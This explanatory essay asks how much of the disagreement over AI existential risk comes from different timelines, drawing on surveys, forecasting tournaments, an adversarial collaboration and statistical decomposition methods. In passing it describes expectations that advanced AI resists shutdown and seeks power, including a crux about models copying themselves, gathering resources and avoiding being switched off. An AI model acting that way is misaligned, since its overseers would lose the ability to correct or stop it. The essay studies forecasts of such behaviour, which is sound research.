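# How much of the disagreement about AI risk is disagreement about time

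## What a statement about AI risk leaves unsaid

People who study or build artificial intelligence often express its danger as a single number, p(doom), which is their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. Published estimates run from effectively zero to near certainty. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the subject, lists the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio at 20% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026). Some of this spread may come from people attaching their numbers to different events and dates without saying so, rather than from disagreement about what AI will do.

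If one person puts the risk from AI at 5% and another at 50%, they may disagree tenfold about AI, or they may have answered different questions, which can look almost identical. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares two such answers. In a 2023 survey for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In March 2026, 89 people waiting to hear Soares speak at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote, answered nearly the same question, and their median fell in the 40–60% band.

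Kestin and Soares offer several reasons for the gap. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event with that title. They picked from seven bands, whereas the researchers had typed in a number. More than two years of AI progress lay between the two surveys. And the audience, unlike the researchers, had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". That assumption alone could produce a large gap. A person might put the risk at 50% if development is unimpeded and at zero otherwise, and give only a 10% chance that governments will leave the companies alone. That person should answer 5% to the researchers' question and 50% to the audience's. Nobody knows how much of the real gap arose this way.

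### The four parts of a risk statement

To compare two risk estimates, a reader needs to know the harm, the deadline in the risk question (such as "by 2100"), the capability the AI must have reached, and what governments and companies do in the meantime.

A public dispute in September 2026 shows how easily the details of a statement about AI risk are lost. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human goals, backed him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at over 10% "within the next decade", according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026). His statement includes a harm and a deadline, roughly September 2036, which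 is more than most such statements include. Within a day, Maxwell's summary had added the condition "without proper safeguards", which Hubinger had not attached to his number. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), published in the same period, opened with a warning about "this decade", which is Coxon's deadline and about six years earlier than Hubinger's.

People who talk about AI risk differ over the harm they have in mind at least as much as over the date. Scribner notes that some use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a phrase that could cover all of these and more. It also quotes Paul Christiano, a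 former head of alignment at OpenAI who has since joined its board, and who separates two harms. He expects that if people build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) without more robust alignment, they will permanently lose control of it, and that in that case "most people could die". Because he expects the loss of control but regards the deaths as possible, he could give quite different probabilities for the two.

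The "if" in Christiano's sentence also makes it a claim about conditional risk, which is the probability of the harm given that the stated capability has arrived. A person can think the conditional risk is high and the overall risk is low if they doubt that anyone will build such a system soon. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists four readings of p(doom) that mix overall and conditional risk: death from AI within 5–10 years, death within 80–200 years, death shortly after artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work), and death shortly after superintelligence. King adds in a footnote that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means death from AI at any time.

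People most often leave out what response to the risk they are assuming, perhaps because it feels like part of the forecast. One reader of *Stop talking about p(doom)* objected that p(doom) takes no account of what anyone does about the risk, and might be far lower under effective global regulation. Specifying the response in the question also causes problems. One option discussed under *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is to ask how high the risk would be if people built superintelligence soon, with present techniques. A commenter replied that developers will have moved on to other techniques by then, and that someone will inevitably quote the answer as a forecast of what will happen.

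| Statement | Harm | Deadline | Capability | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: over 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amodei: 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Christiano: "I expect" | Permanent loss of control | Not stated | Superintelligence | No more robust alignment |
| AI researchers, 2023: median 5% | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Not stated | "Future AI advances" | Not stated |
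| Harvard audience in Kestin and Soares: median about 50% | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Not stated | "Future AI advances" | Companies largely unimpeded |

No row is complete.

### Three meanings of "time horizon"

Time enters these statements in three ways, and people use "time horizon" or "timeline" loosely for all of them.

The *arrival date* is the year by which a person expects a stated level of AI capability to exist. Suppose two people agree that AI able to do all scientific research would carry a 20% chance of catastrophe within a few years of its arrival, but one expects it in 2032 and the other in 2090. If a journalist asks both for the risk by 2050, the first will say about 20% and the second close to zero. Their answers make them look like opponents, even though they agree about how dangerous the technology is.

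People who share every belief about AI can give different risk estimates if they have different *deadlines* in mind, and so can one person. A commenter on King's post described people who think that today's language models will not lead to AGI, but that whatever does lead there will be hard to align. Such a person would give a low risk before 2030 and a high one before 2100. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, AI-risk sceptics gave a 30% chance of catastrophic outcomes over 1,000 years. Readers who saw that figure without the time frame would think the sceptics were alarmed.

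The *planning horizon* is how far ahead a person counts consequences when deciding what to do now. It reflects priorities, so two people with identical forecasts can have different horizons. Both might expect AGI in 2060 and a 10% risk afterwards, but one wants to start now because the preparation may take decades, while the other thinks work done so early will be useless by the time it matters.

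A survey question can combine when AGI will arrive with whether it is worth worrying about. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts whether AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", and 42% agreed. But a person can reject that statement because they think AGI is near, or because they think it is far off but still worth worrying about. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If everyone answered both items, at least 19% agreed with both. They may have had in mind catastrophes that don't require AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, or they may have thought that worrying was other people's responsibility.

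(A further use of the phrase belongs to the evaluation group METR, whose task-completion time horizon measures how long a task, in human working time, an AI can finish. It is a measure of capability and has no bearing on how far ahead anyone is forecasting.)

### The parties

The dispute has more than two sides, and these groups overlap at the edges.

- Concerned safety researchers, such as Hubinger and Christiano, work on alignment and think a catastrophe likely enough to plan around. Many expect sufficiently advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.
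- Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions. One way into the group is high accuracy on Good Judgment Open, an online geopolitical forecasting tournament, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains.
- Some people see AI as a normal technology, a phrase that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made current. They compare it to electricity or the internet and expect it to spread slowly, with people in charge. Field found a related cluster of experts who regard AI as a "controllable tool" that its users can switch off.
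- Other critics put present harms first and object to the attention that extinction gets. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses Joy Buolamwini, who makes this case in her book *Unmasking AI*, and the AI executive Aidan Gomez. It finds loose terms in both camps: Buolamwini moves between lethal weapons and structural violence without marking the difference, and Bengio uses "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as if they were synonyms.
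- The general public mostly meets the subject through headlines. Inside a lab, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, Axios observes, while outsiders hear it as they would hear a one-in-ten chance of a plane crash.

### What the evidence can show

Expert surveys ask many people the same questions, and researchers can repeat them; AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes rounds of its survey of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. One standing worry is who answers, since Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. A bigger worry is whether respondents notice a question's exact wording. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues gave each participant one of three versions of the extinction question: one about AI advances in general, one about human inability to control AI, and one about AI advances within the next 100 years. The general version, which had no deadline, drew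 a mean of 16.2%, and the 100-year version a mean of 14.4%. The averages alone can't settle whether the researchers think nearly all the danger falls within the century or whether they hardly noticed the deadline.

The probabilities people give are also rough and can shift quickly. Scribner reports that Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10–20%, said in August 2026 that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". At Harvard, the audience's median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70% after roughly an hour of talk and questions, although 61% of the audience stayed in the same band.

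The organisers of a forecasting tournament specify the harm and the deadline in advance, and participants debate before settling on a number, which removes some of the ambiguity. 80,000 Hours reports that in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts gave a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, superforecasters gave 0.38%, and long debate barely narrowed the gap. Forecasters earn trust by being right about questions that resolve, but nobody will be able to score a forecast for 2100 for decades. A commenter on King's post pointed out that the incentives are odd too, because people who think everyone else is underestimating doom don't expect to be alive to benefit if they are right.

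An adversarial collaboration is a joint study in which people who disagree settle in advance what evidence would change their views. In 2023, researchers ran one with a group concerned about AI risk and a group sceptical of it. The format is the best available for finding a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the risk. But it takes a lot of time from a few hand-picked people, so it reveals much about them and less about how common their reasons are.

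Debate and interview transcripts record which arguments people raise when nobody has given them a list of options. Field had a language model extract the objections from 42 transcripts of interviews with AI experts, then turned the top nine into survey statements. But the interviewer had presented the standard arguments for existential risk to every expert, and what people bring up depends on what someone has just said to them, as well as on their audience. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and express fear in private. Counting the arguments in a transcript shows what a speaker thought worth saying, which may not be the reason for the speaker's estimate of the risk.

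Opinion polls can represent a whole country, but their questions tend to leave out most of the four parts. In July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war; about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. The statement has no deadline and no probability, so people with very different estimates can agree with it. Kestin and Soares have data on both agreement and probability from the same audience. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the statement but only 57% put the risk at 40% or higher, so at least 36% agreed while giving a lower number.

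### Four explanations of the gap

If two people's numbers still differ after all this, there are four possible reasons, and more than one can apply.

- They have different dates in mind. They would give similar odds once a given kind of AI existed, but they expect it in different decades or are answering for different deadlines. The timing share is the part of the gap that would close if both had the same arrival dates.
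- They mean different things by advanced AI. One pictures software that does most office work, the other a system that out-thinks every human scientist. Here the gap should shrink once both estimate the risk from the same described system.
- They are worried about different harms, so that one person's number covers extinction only and another's includes a lasting loss of control or the damage that AI does already. In that case they should come closer when someone asks about one harm at a time.
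- They have different models of how AI and society behave. They could agree on the date, the system and the harm, and still disagree about whether such an AI would resist control, or whether governments and companies would catch the problem in time.

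## How to calculate the share of a disagreement that is due to timing

To calculate the timing share, we give two people the same arrival dates, so we have to choose whose dates to use. In the invented example below, the share is 88% or 7%, depending on that choice.

The simplest model splits a person's estimate in two:

> risk by the deadline = probability that the capability arrives by then × conditional risk

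Conditional risk here counts only harm that happens by the deadline. The formula assumes that AI below the stated capability can't cause the harm.

Suppose A and B each estimate the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2050. A thinks AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by then and puts the conditional risk, meaning the chance of catastrophe by 2050 if AGI does arrive by then, at 25%, so A's estimate is 20%. B thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by then and puts the conditional risk at 2%, so B's estimate is 0.2%. The gap is 19.8 percentage points, and A's estimate is 100 times B's. Combining each person's probability of AGI with the other's conditional risk gives two more estimates, which neither of them holds.

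| | A's conditional risk (25%) | B's conditional risk (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| A's dates (80% by 2050) | 20% | 1.6% |
| B's dates (10% by 2050) | 2.5% | 0.2% |

If A adopts B's dates, A's estimate falls from 20% to 2.5%, which closes 17.5 of the 19.8 percentage points between them, or 88% of the gap. If B adopts A's dates instead, B's estimate rises from 0.2% to 1.6%, which closes 1.4 points, or 7%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so someone could report the first figure to show that A and B mainly disagree about dates, or the second to show the opposite.

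The figures differ because the model multiplies the probability that AGI arrives by the conditional risk. The 70-point difference over whether AGI arrives by 2050 therefore changes A's estimate a lot, because A thinks arrival is dangerous, and B's very little, because B doesn't. Likewise, a change in conditional risk has more effect when combined with A's early dates. Starting from A's estimate, adopting B's dates alone would close 88% of the gap and adopting B's conditional risk alone would close 93%, which adds up to 181%. Starting from B's estimate, adopting A's dates alone would close 7% and adopting A's conditional risk alone would close 12%, which adds up to 19%. The first total is so much larger because a high estimate needs both early dates and a high conditional risk, so changing either one lowers A's estimate most of the way to B's but barely raises B's.

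### Two standard tools

Demographers and economists faced this problem decades ago. In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for explaining why two populations have different death rates. One may have a higher rate because its people are older or because they die more often at each age. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately published a regression version for wage gaps, which splits the gap into differences in workers' characteristics and differences in how employers reward those characteristics. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) reports that all three worked independently and shows that Kitagawa's method is a special case of the later one. Many researchers now call these methods Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition.

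The method also works for probabilities. *Understanding Differences in Cancer Survival between Populations* applies it to the chance of surviving breast cancer in different Danish regions, and notes that it works whenever one quantity is the product of two others. For A and B, arrival dates replace the age mix, and conditional risk replaces the death rate at each age.

Kitagawa's two-part version weights each difference by the average of the other factor. The difference in arrival probability is 70 points and the average conditional risk is 13.5%, so timing accounts for 9.45 points of the gap. The difference in conditional risk is 23 points and the average arrival probability is 45%, so conditional risk accounts for the remaining 10.35 points. The timing share is 48%, halfway between 7% and 88%.

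She also had a three-part version, which keeps the joint effect separate. For A and B, it attributes 7% of the disagreement to dates, 12% to conditional risk and 81% to the combination. There is a good case for leaving that 81% undivided. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) compares such a joint effect to instant coffee, which needs both powder and water. If the pleasure of drinking it has to be credited to one ingredient, the choice depends on which went into the cup first.

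Shapley averaging, the other standard tool, changes A's numbers to B's one factor at a time, records how much of the gap closes when the dates change, and averages that share over every possible order. Lloyd Shapley devised the method in game theory to divide a group's winnings among the players, and Shorrocks (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, adapted it to the study of inequality. If the dates change first, A goes from 20% to 2.5% to 0.2%, and dates account for 88% of the gap. If conditional risk changes first, A goes from 20% to 1.6% to 0.2%, and dates account for 7%. The average is 48% again, because Shapley's method and Kitagawa's averaged weights are the same calculation when two factors are multiplied together.

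Shapley averaging becomes more useful when there are more than two factors. If someone splits conditional risk into the chance that people lose control of AI and the chance that this kills them, there are three factors and six orders in which to change them. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties that only this method has in combination: the shares add up to the whole, the order doesn't matter, a factor that never changes the result gets nothing, and the shares of a sum are the sums of the shares. These properties are reasonable to want, but they require splitting the joint effect equally, which is a convention and provides no information about A or B.

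### The logarithmic version

A and B can also compare their estimates as multiples. A's estimate is 100 times B's because their arrival probabilities differ by a factor of 8 and their conditional risks by a factor of 12.5, and 8 × 12.5 = 100. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so timing accounts for log 8 ÷ log 100, or 45%, of the disagreement and conditional risk for the other 55%.

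The order doesn't affect the ratio here. If A adopts B's dates, A's estimate is 2.5% and B's is 0.2%. If B adopts A's dates, A's estimate is 20% and B's is 1.6%. A's estimate is 12.5 times B's in both cases, although the remaining gap is 2.3 percentage points in the first and 18.4 in the second.

Energy researchers use a version of this method, called the logarithmic mean Divisia index (LMDI), that converts the result back into ordinary units. *The LMDI approach to decomposition analysis* (Ang, 2005) gives a practical guide to it. For A and B, the index assigns about 9 of the 19.8 points to timing, which is the same 45%.

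This is close to the 48% from averaging only by coincidence. If A put the conditional risk at 90% and B at 0.1%, with the same dates as before, averaging would still attribute about 44% of the disagreement to timing, but the logarithmic share would fall to 23%, because the conditional risks would differ by a factor of 900. The logarithmic version also fails if anyone answers exactly zero, because zero has no logarithm. And it treats a fall from 20% to 2% as equal to a fall from 0.2% to 0.02%, although the first would matter much more to someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe.

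### Which figure to quote

These figures answer different questions.

- The 88% describes what would happen to A's estimate if A became convinced that AGI was far off, perhaps because progress had stalled. It is the right figure for asking how much of A's alarm depends on early dates.
- The 7% describes what would happen if B became convinced that AGI was near. Anyone who hopes that faster progress will bring the sceptics round should quote this one.
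- The 48% describes what would happen if they met halfway. If both settled on a 45% chance of arrival by 2050, A would hold 11.25% and B 0.9%, and 48% of the gap would have closed. It suits a comparison across many pairs of people, where there is no reason to favour one side.
- The 45% is for people who think in multiples, and it makes most sense when estimates range over several orders of magnitude, as estimates of AI risk do.

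A single figure is easy to misread, so a careful writer would report both swaps, then whichever summary fits the purpose. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, recommend the same for decompositions in general because they found that the two directions can give opposite signs. They compared death rates for men and women in intensive care, using 139 subsets of one hospital dataset. With ordinary linear regression, at least one component changed sign between the two directions in 27 of the subsets, though only 2 of these were significant at the 5% level and most could have been noise. Using a more complex model, TabPFN, didn't solve the problem, since it produced 76 changes of sign, 19 of them significant.

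The sign can't change in the simple model, because a probability is never negative and so earlier dates can only raise the risk. It can change when the conditional risk depends on the arrival date.

### When arrival and risk are spread over years

Nobody expects AGI in exactly one year, and a catastrophe might come long after it arrives. The fuller model takes each possible arrival year, multiplies its probability by the chance that the harm happens between then and the deadline, and adds up the results:

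> R(T) = Σ a(t) × h(T − t), for every year t up to the deadline T

Here *a(t)* is the probability that the capability arrives in year *t*, and *h(s)* is the probability that the harm happens within *s* years of arrival. This is Kitagawa's sum with arrival years in place of age groups. Both swaps work as before, exchanging the *a*'s and keeping the *h*'s unchanged.

The shape of *h* depends on what kind of danger a person has in mind. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) treats the danger as a one-off risk at launch, like the risk of dying in surgery. In that case *h* jumps to its full value at once, and the fuller model reduces to the simple formula. Bostrom also cites a model by Jones in which AI carries a constant risk of extinction every year that it runs, so *h* keeps growing.

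Take someone who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in each of 2030, 2040 and 2050, and a 40% chance of not arriving by the deadline of 2060. They think AI carries a 1% risk of catastrophe in each year after arrival. Arrival in 2030 leaves 30 years of exposure and a 26% risk. Arrival in 2040 leaves an 18% risk, and arrival in 2050 a little under 10%. Multiplying each of these risks by 20% and adding the results gives a total risk of about 11%.

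In the simple formula, this person has a 60% chance of arrival and a conditional risk of 18%. But the 18% depends partly on timing. If they moved all their dates ten years earlier, the conditional risk by 2060 would rise to about 26%, even though their beliefs about how dangerous AI is in a given year had not changed. An analyst using the simple formula would count part of a disagreement about dates as a disagreement about danger. Asking for the risk within a fixed period after arrival, say ten years, avoids this.

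### Moving the deadline

Even without arrival dates, researchers can check for timing by asking the same people about a later deadline. If they differ only over dates, their estimates should meet once the deadline is late enough to include the later arrival. If they differ over conditional risk, extending the deadline won't remove that difference.

In the table, the person who expects AGI early gives it an 80% chance of arriving by 2050, 95% by 2100 and 100% by 2150. The person who expects it late gives it 10%, 60% and 95%. The risk occurs once, soon after AGI arrives.

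| Deadline | Early and late dates, both with a conditional risk of 20% | Gap | Conditional risks of 25% and 2%, both with early dates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 16% and 2% | 14 points | 20% and 1.6% | 18.4 points |
| 2100 | 19% and 12% | 7 points | 23.8% and 1.9% | 21.9 points |
| 2150 | 20% and 19% | 1 point | 25% and 2% | 23 points |

The gap caused by dates nearly disappears, while the gap caused by conditional risk grows slightly in percentage points and stays at a factor of 12.5.

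The test works better on ratios than on gaps in points, which can mislead when a pair differs over both dates and conditional risk, as most real pairs will. Suppose A has the early dates and B the late ones, which match what they said about 2050. By 2150 A's estimate has risen to 25% and B's to 1.9%, so the gap has grown from 19.8 points to 23.1, which could wrongly suggest that dates had nothing to do with the disagreement. The ratio of A's estimate to B's, however, falls from 100 for 2050 to 13 for 2150, because almost all of the factor of 8 that came from dates has gone and the factor of 12.5 that came from conditional risk remains.

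This calculation has two limits. Both people must think the capability will arrive eventually, since someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of never being built will have a lower risk estimate than the other however late the deadline. The danger must also be mostly over soon after arrival. If it builds up every year, a distant enough deadline brings everyone's estimate close to 100%. For example, a yearly risk of 1% adds up to about 40% over 50 years and nearly 100% over 1,000 years, while a yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to about 5% and 63%. The ratio between the two estimates shrinks from eight to less than two, even though the disagreement isn't about timing.

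### What breaks the method

**Arrival dates and conditional risk are linked.** The swap assumes that A can adopt B's dates and keep the same conditional risk. Many people who changed their dates would also change their conditional risk, because an earlier arrival leaves less time to prepare. The forecasting site Metaculus, in *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on…* (2022), put the existential risk at 50% if AGI arrives in 2025–29, 28% in 2030–39, 16% in 2040–59 and 15% in 2060–99.

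Suppose two people both accept those figures, but one is sure that AGI will arrive in 2029 and the other is sure it will arrive in 2070. They will put the risk by 2100 at roughly 50% and 15%, respectively. They disagree only about the date, but the simple formula gives a timing share of zero because both are certain that AGI will arrive before 2100, which makes their arrival probabilities equal.

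The remedy is to let the conditional risk change with the dates, if the person believes it would. In Bostrom's model, for example, the chance of a catastrophic launch falls as safety work advances. If A thinks the delay implied by B's dates would cut the conditional risk from 25% to 9%, adopting those dates lowers A's overall risk estimate to 0.9% and closes 96% of the gap instead of 88%. The surest way to learn what conditional risk each person assigns to a given date is to ask for the risk if AI arrives in a specific year, as some forecasting studies do.

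This link also allows the two swaps to change the gap in opposite directions. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist both expect AGI by 2100. The pessimist gives 90% to the 2030s and 10% to the 2060s, and puts the risk at 30% if it arrives early and 10% if it arrives late, since there would be more time for safety research. The optimist reverses those probabilities, and puts the risk at 1% if it arrives early and 3% if it arrives late, since by then far more groups could build it. Their overall risk estimates are 28% and 2.8%. If the pessimist adopts the optimist's dates, their estimate falls to 12% and most of the gap closes. If the optimist adopts the pessimist's dates, their estimate also falls, to 1.2%, and the gap widens. Averaging the two swaps gives a timing share of 29%, which describes neither swap. Quintero and colleagues object to Shapley averaging for this reason.

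**Multiplying group medians can misstate the median overall risk.** Surveys usually publish the median answer to each question, but the person with the median arrival probability may not be the person with the median conditional risk. Suppose three people give arrival probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, and conditional risks of 50%, 2% and 10%. The medians are 50% and 10%, which multiply to 5%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 45%, 1% and 1%, with a median of 1%.

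The error can also be in the opposite direction. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports superforecasters' estimates for Carlsmith's six-premise argument that AI systems seeking power could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Their medians for the premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to about 0.2%. Their median for the whole argument was 1%, about five times as high. Some of them may also have failed to assume, at each step, that all the earlier premises were true, a concern the survey raised with them directly. An analyst with individual answers should calculate the timing share for each pair of people, then take the median of those shares. With only published medians, the result is at best a rough guide.

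**The result depends on which capability is chosen.** The same superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, but an 80% chance of what Carlsmith calls APS systems, meaning AI that has advanced capabilities, can plan, and understands its own strategic position. Carlsmith notes that the two thresholds differ but doubts that the difference justifies so large a gap. A calculation of how much of a dispute with these forecasters is due to timing would start from an arrival probability twice as high for APS systems as for AGI.

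The choice of capability can change the timing share even if A and B keep the same beliefs. Suppose both think only superintelligence could cause a catastrophe. A thinks that if AGI arrives by 2050, it has a 50% chance of leading to superintelligence by then, and that superintelligence would carry a 50% risk of catastrophe. B puts those figures at 10% and 20%. Their conditional risks given AGI are still 25% and 2%. But if the analyst takes superintelligence as the capability, A's calculation becomes 0.4 × 0.5 and B's becomes 0.01 × 0.2. The totals are still 20% and 0.2%, but the arrival probabilities now differ by a factor of 40, and the logarithmic timing share rises from 45% to 80%. This is because their disagreement about how quickly AGI leads to superintelligence now counts as timing instead of conditional risk. If the analyst picks a capability that AI already has, the timing share is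 zero.

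## The view that the two sides mainly disagree about when

On this view, sceptics and worried researchers expect much the same thing to happen, but in different centuries. Most sceptics accept that AI will eventually become very powerful and that this may end badly, but they don't expect it soon enough to matter for a question that stops at 2100. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues quote a sceptical forecaster, under the alias James, who would judge the risk quite differently if the question were about "the 22nd, 23rd, or 24th century". If James is typical, the two sides' estimates should be closer when the deadline is far enough in the future.

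Most of the evidence both for and against this view comes from two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI).

### The 2022 tournament

FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Hadshar, in a summary written with FRI, counts 169 forecasters, a mix of superforecasters and experts on particular risks. They estimated the chance of various disasters, wrote out their reasons and argued with their teammates. FRI paid cash prizes to those whose comments their teammates found most useful.

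The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a broader category of AI catastrophe by 2100, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts.

The experts' estimate for extinction is about 8 times the superforecasters', but only 2.6 percentage points higher. Their estimate for catastrophe is less than 6 times as high, but nearly 10 points higher. Including milder disasters therefore narrows the disagreement as a ratio but widens it in percentage points. Karger, the economist who led the tournament, discusses which measure to use in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The ratio matters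 to someone multiplying the risk by the harm a disaster would do, while the difference in points matters to someone who wants to keep the risk below a fixed level such as 5%.

Karger's team compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found that their median forecasts for the next few years hardly differed. If different arrival dates explained the gap in risk estimates, the most worried should have expected faster progress. Experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters in 2035, a small difference compared with the eightfold gap in their risk estimates. Both dates turned out to be far too late. These results are evidence only against a disagreement about the near future. Karger points out that the early part of an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line, so two people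 could agree about 2025 and disagree completely about 2060.

General pessimism could also explain some of the gap. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's data, shows that people who gave higher odds of a biological catastrophe also gave higher odds of one from AI or nuclear weapons. The correlation extended to risks with no obvious connection to each other. When a person expects AI to arrive can't explain their fear of nuclear war. But pessimism can't be the whole explanation either, because the gap between experts and superforecasters was much larger for AI than for the other risks.

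The tournament may also have understated the gap. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong. He suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy working on the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly heard the arguments for AI risk. FRI therefore ran a smaller, more intensive study with 22 people in April and May 2023, which covered only AI risk.

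The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and had stood out for the quality of their reasoning or for being easy to work with. The eleven members of the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. FRI expected each of them to put the risk above 10%. It found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study, and then through a wider search.

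Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on a private forum, and every two weeks each person had a one-to-one call with someone from the other group. On each call, both had to summarise the other's position and look for cruxes. The sceptics also read a set of essays on AI risk and could question experts from DeepMind and elsewhere.

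The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues counted either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". They defined such a collapse as a world economy below $1 trillion a year or a population below one million, beginning before 2100 and lasting at least a million years. A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would not count if the roughly 80 million survivors eventually rebuilt.

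The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% during the study, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. At the end, the lowest concerned estimate (2.4%) was still above the highest sceptical one (2%). Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them gave the policy response to AI as the reason. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments and the public were starting to take notice. So some of the small convergence came from the news and would have happened without the debate.

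The disagreement doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding. When each side wrote down the other's best arguments, the results closely matched what the other had written for itself. It is also not unusual for such an exercise to change few minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in similar collaborations. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% that they had not, and 41% that it was complicated.

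The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) chose the participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap results from how they were recruited. Eleven people whom a funder's network recommended also can't represent everyone who worries about AI. In FRI's public dataset for the study, *adversarial-collab*, the same participant can have different overall risk estimates beside different questions. Yael, one of the concerned participants, is listed at 22.9% in one place and 17.5% in another. Most evidence that people can forecast at all comes from questions that resolve within two years.

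*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is the version of the study published in the journal *Risk Analysis*. It was peer reviewed and has two new co-authors. Its title emphasizes how people update their beliefs and "the limits of adversarial collaboration", while the original report's title emphasized the roots of the disagreement.

### How the study measured a crux

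Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and FRI turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which resolve by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high they would put the risk if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then scored the questions in two ways.

*Value of information* measures how much one person expects to learn from the answer. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, who use the measure to test how well AI models choose informative questions, write it as

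> value of information = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)]

Here *p* is the person's present risk estimate, *q* is the probability they give the crux, and *p₁* and *p₀* are the risk estimates they would hold if the crux happened and if it didn't. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The formula takes the person's present uncertainty and subtracts the uncertainty they expect to have once they know whether the crux happened.

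The measure includes *q* because people learn little, on average, from a shocking event they are sure won't happen. The median sceptic would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. But the same sceptic gave those events about a 0.25% chance, so the question scored very low.

*Value of discrimination* measures how much closer two people should expect their views to be once they both know the answer to a question. It is negative if they should expect their views to be further apart.

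The question that did best on this measure was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". The numbers for the pair with the median result were as follows.

| | Blake (sceptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
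| Probability that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk estimate if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk estimate if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

For Yael, the formula gives a value of information equal to about 1.4% of her present uncertainty. For Blake it is close to nothing.

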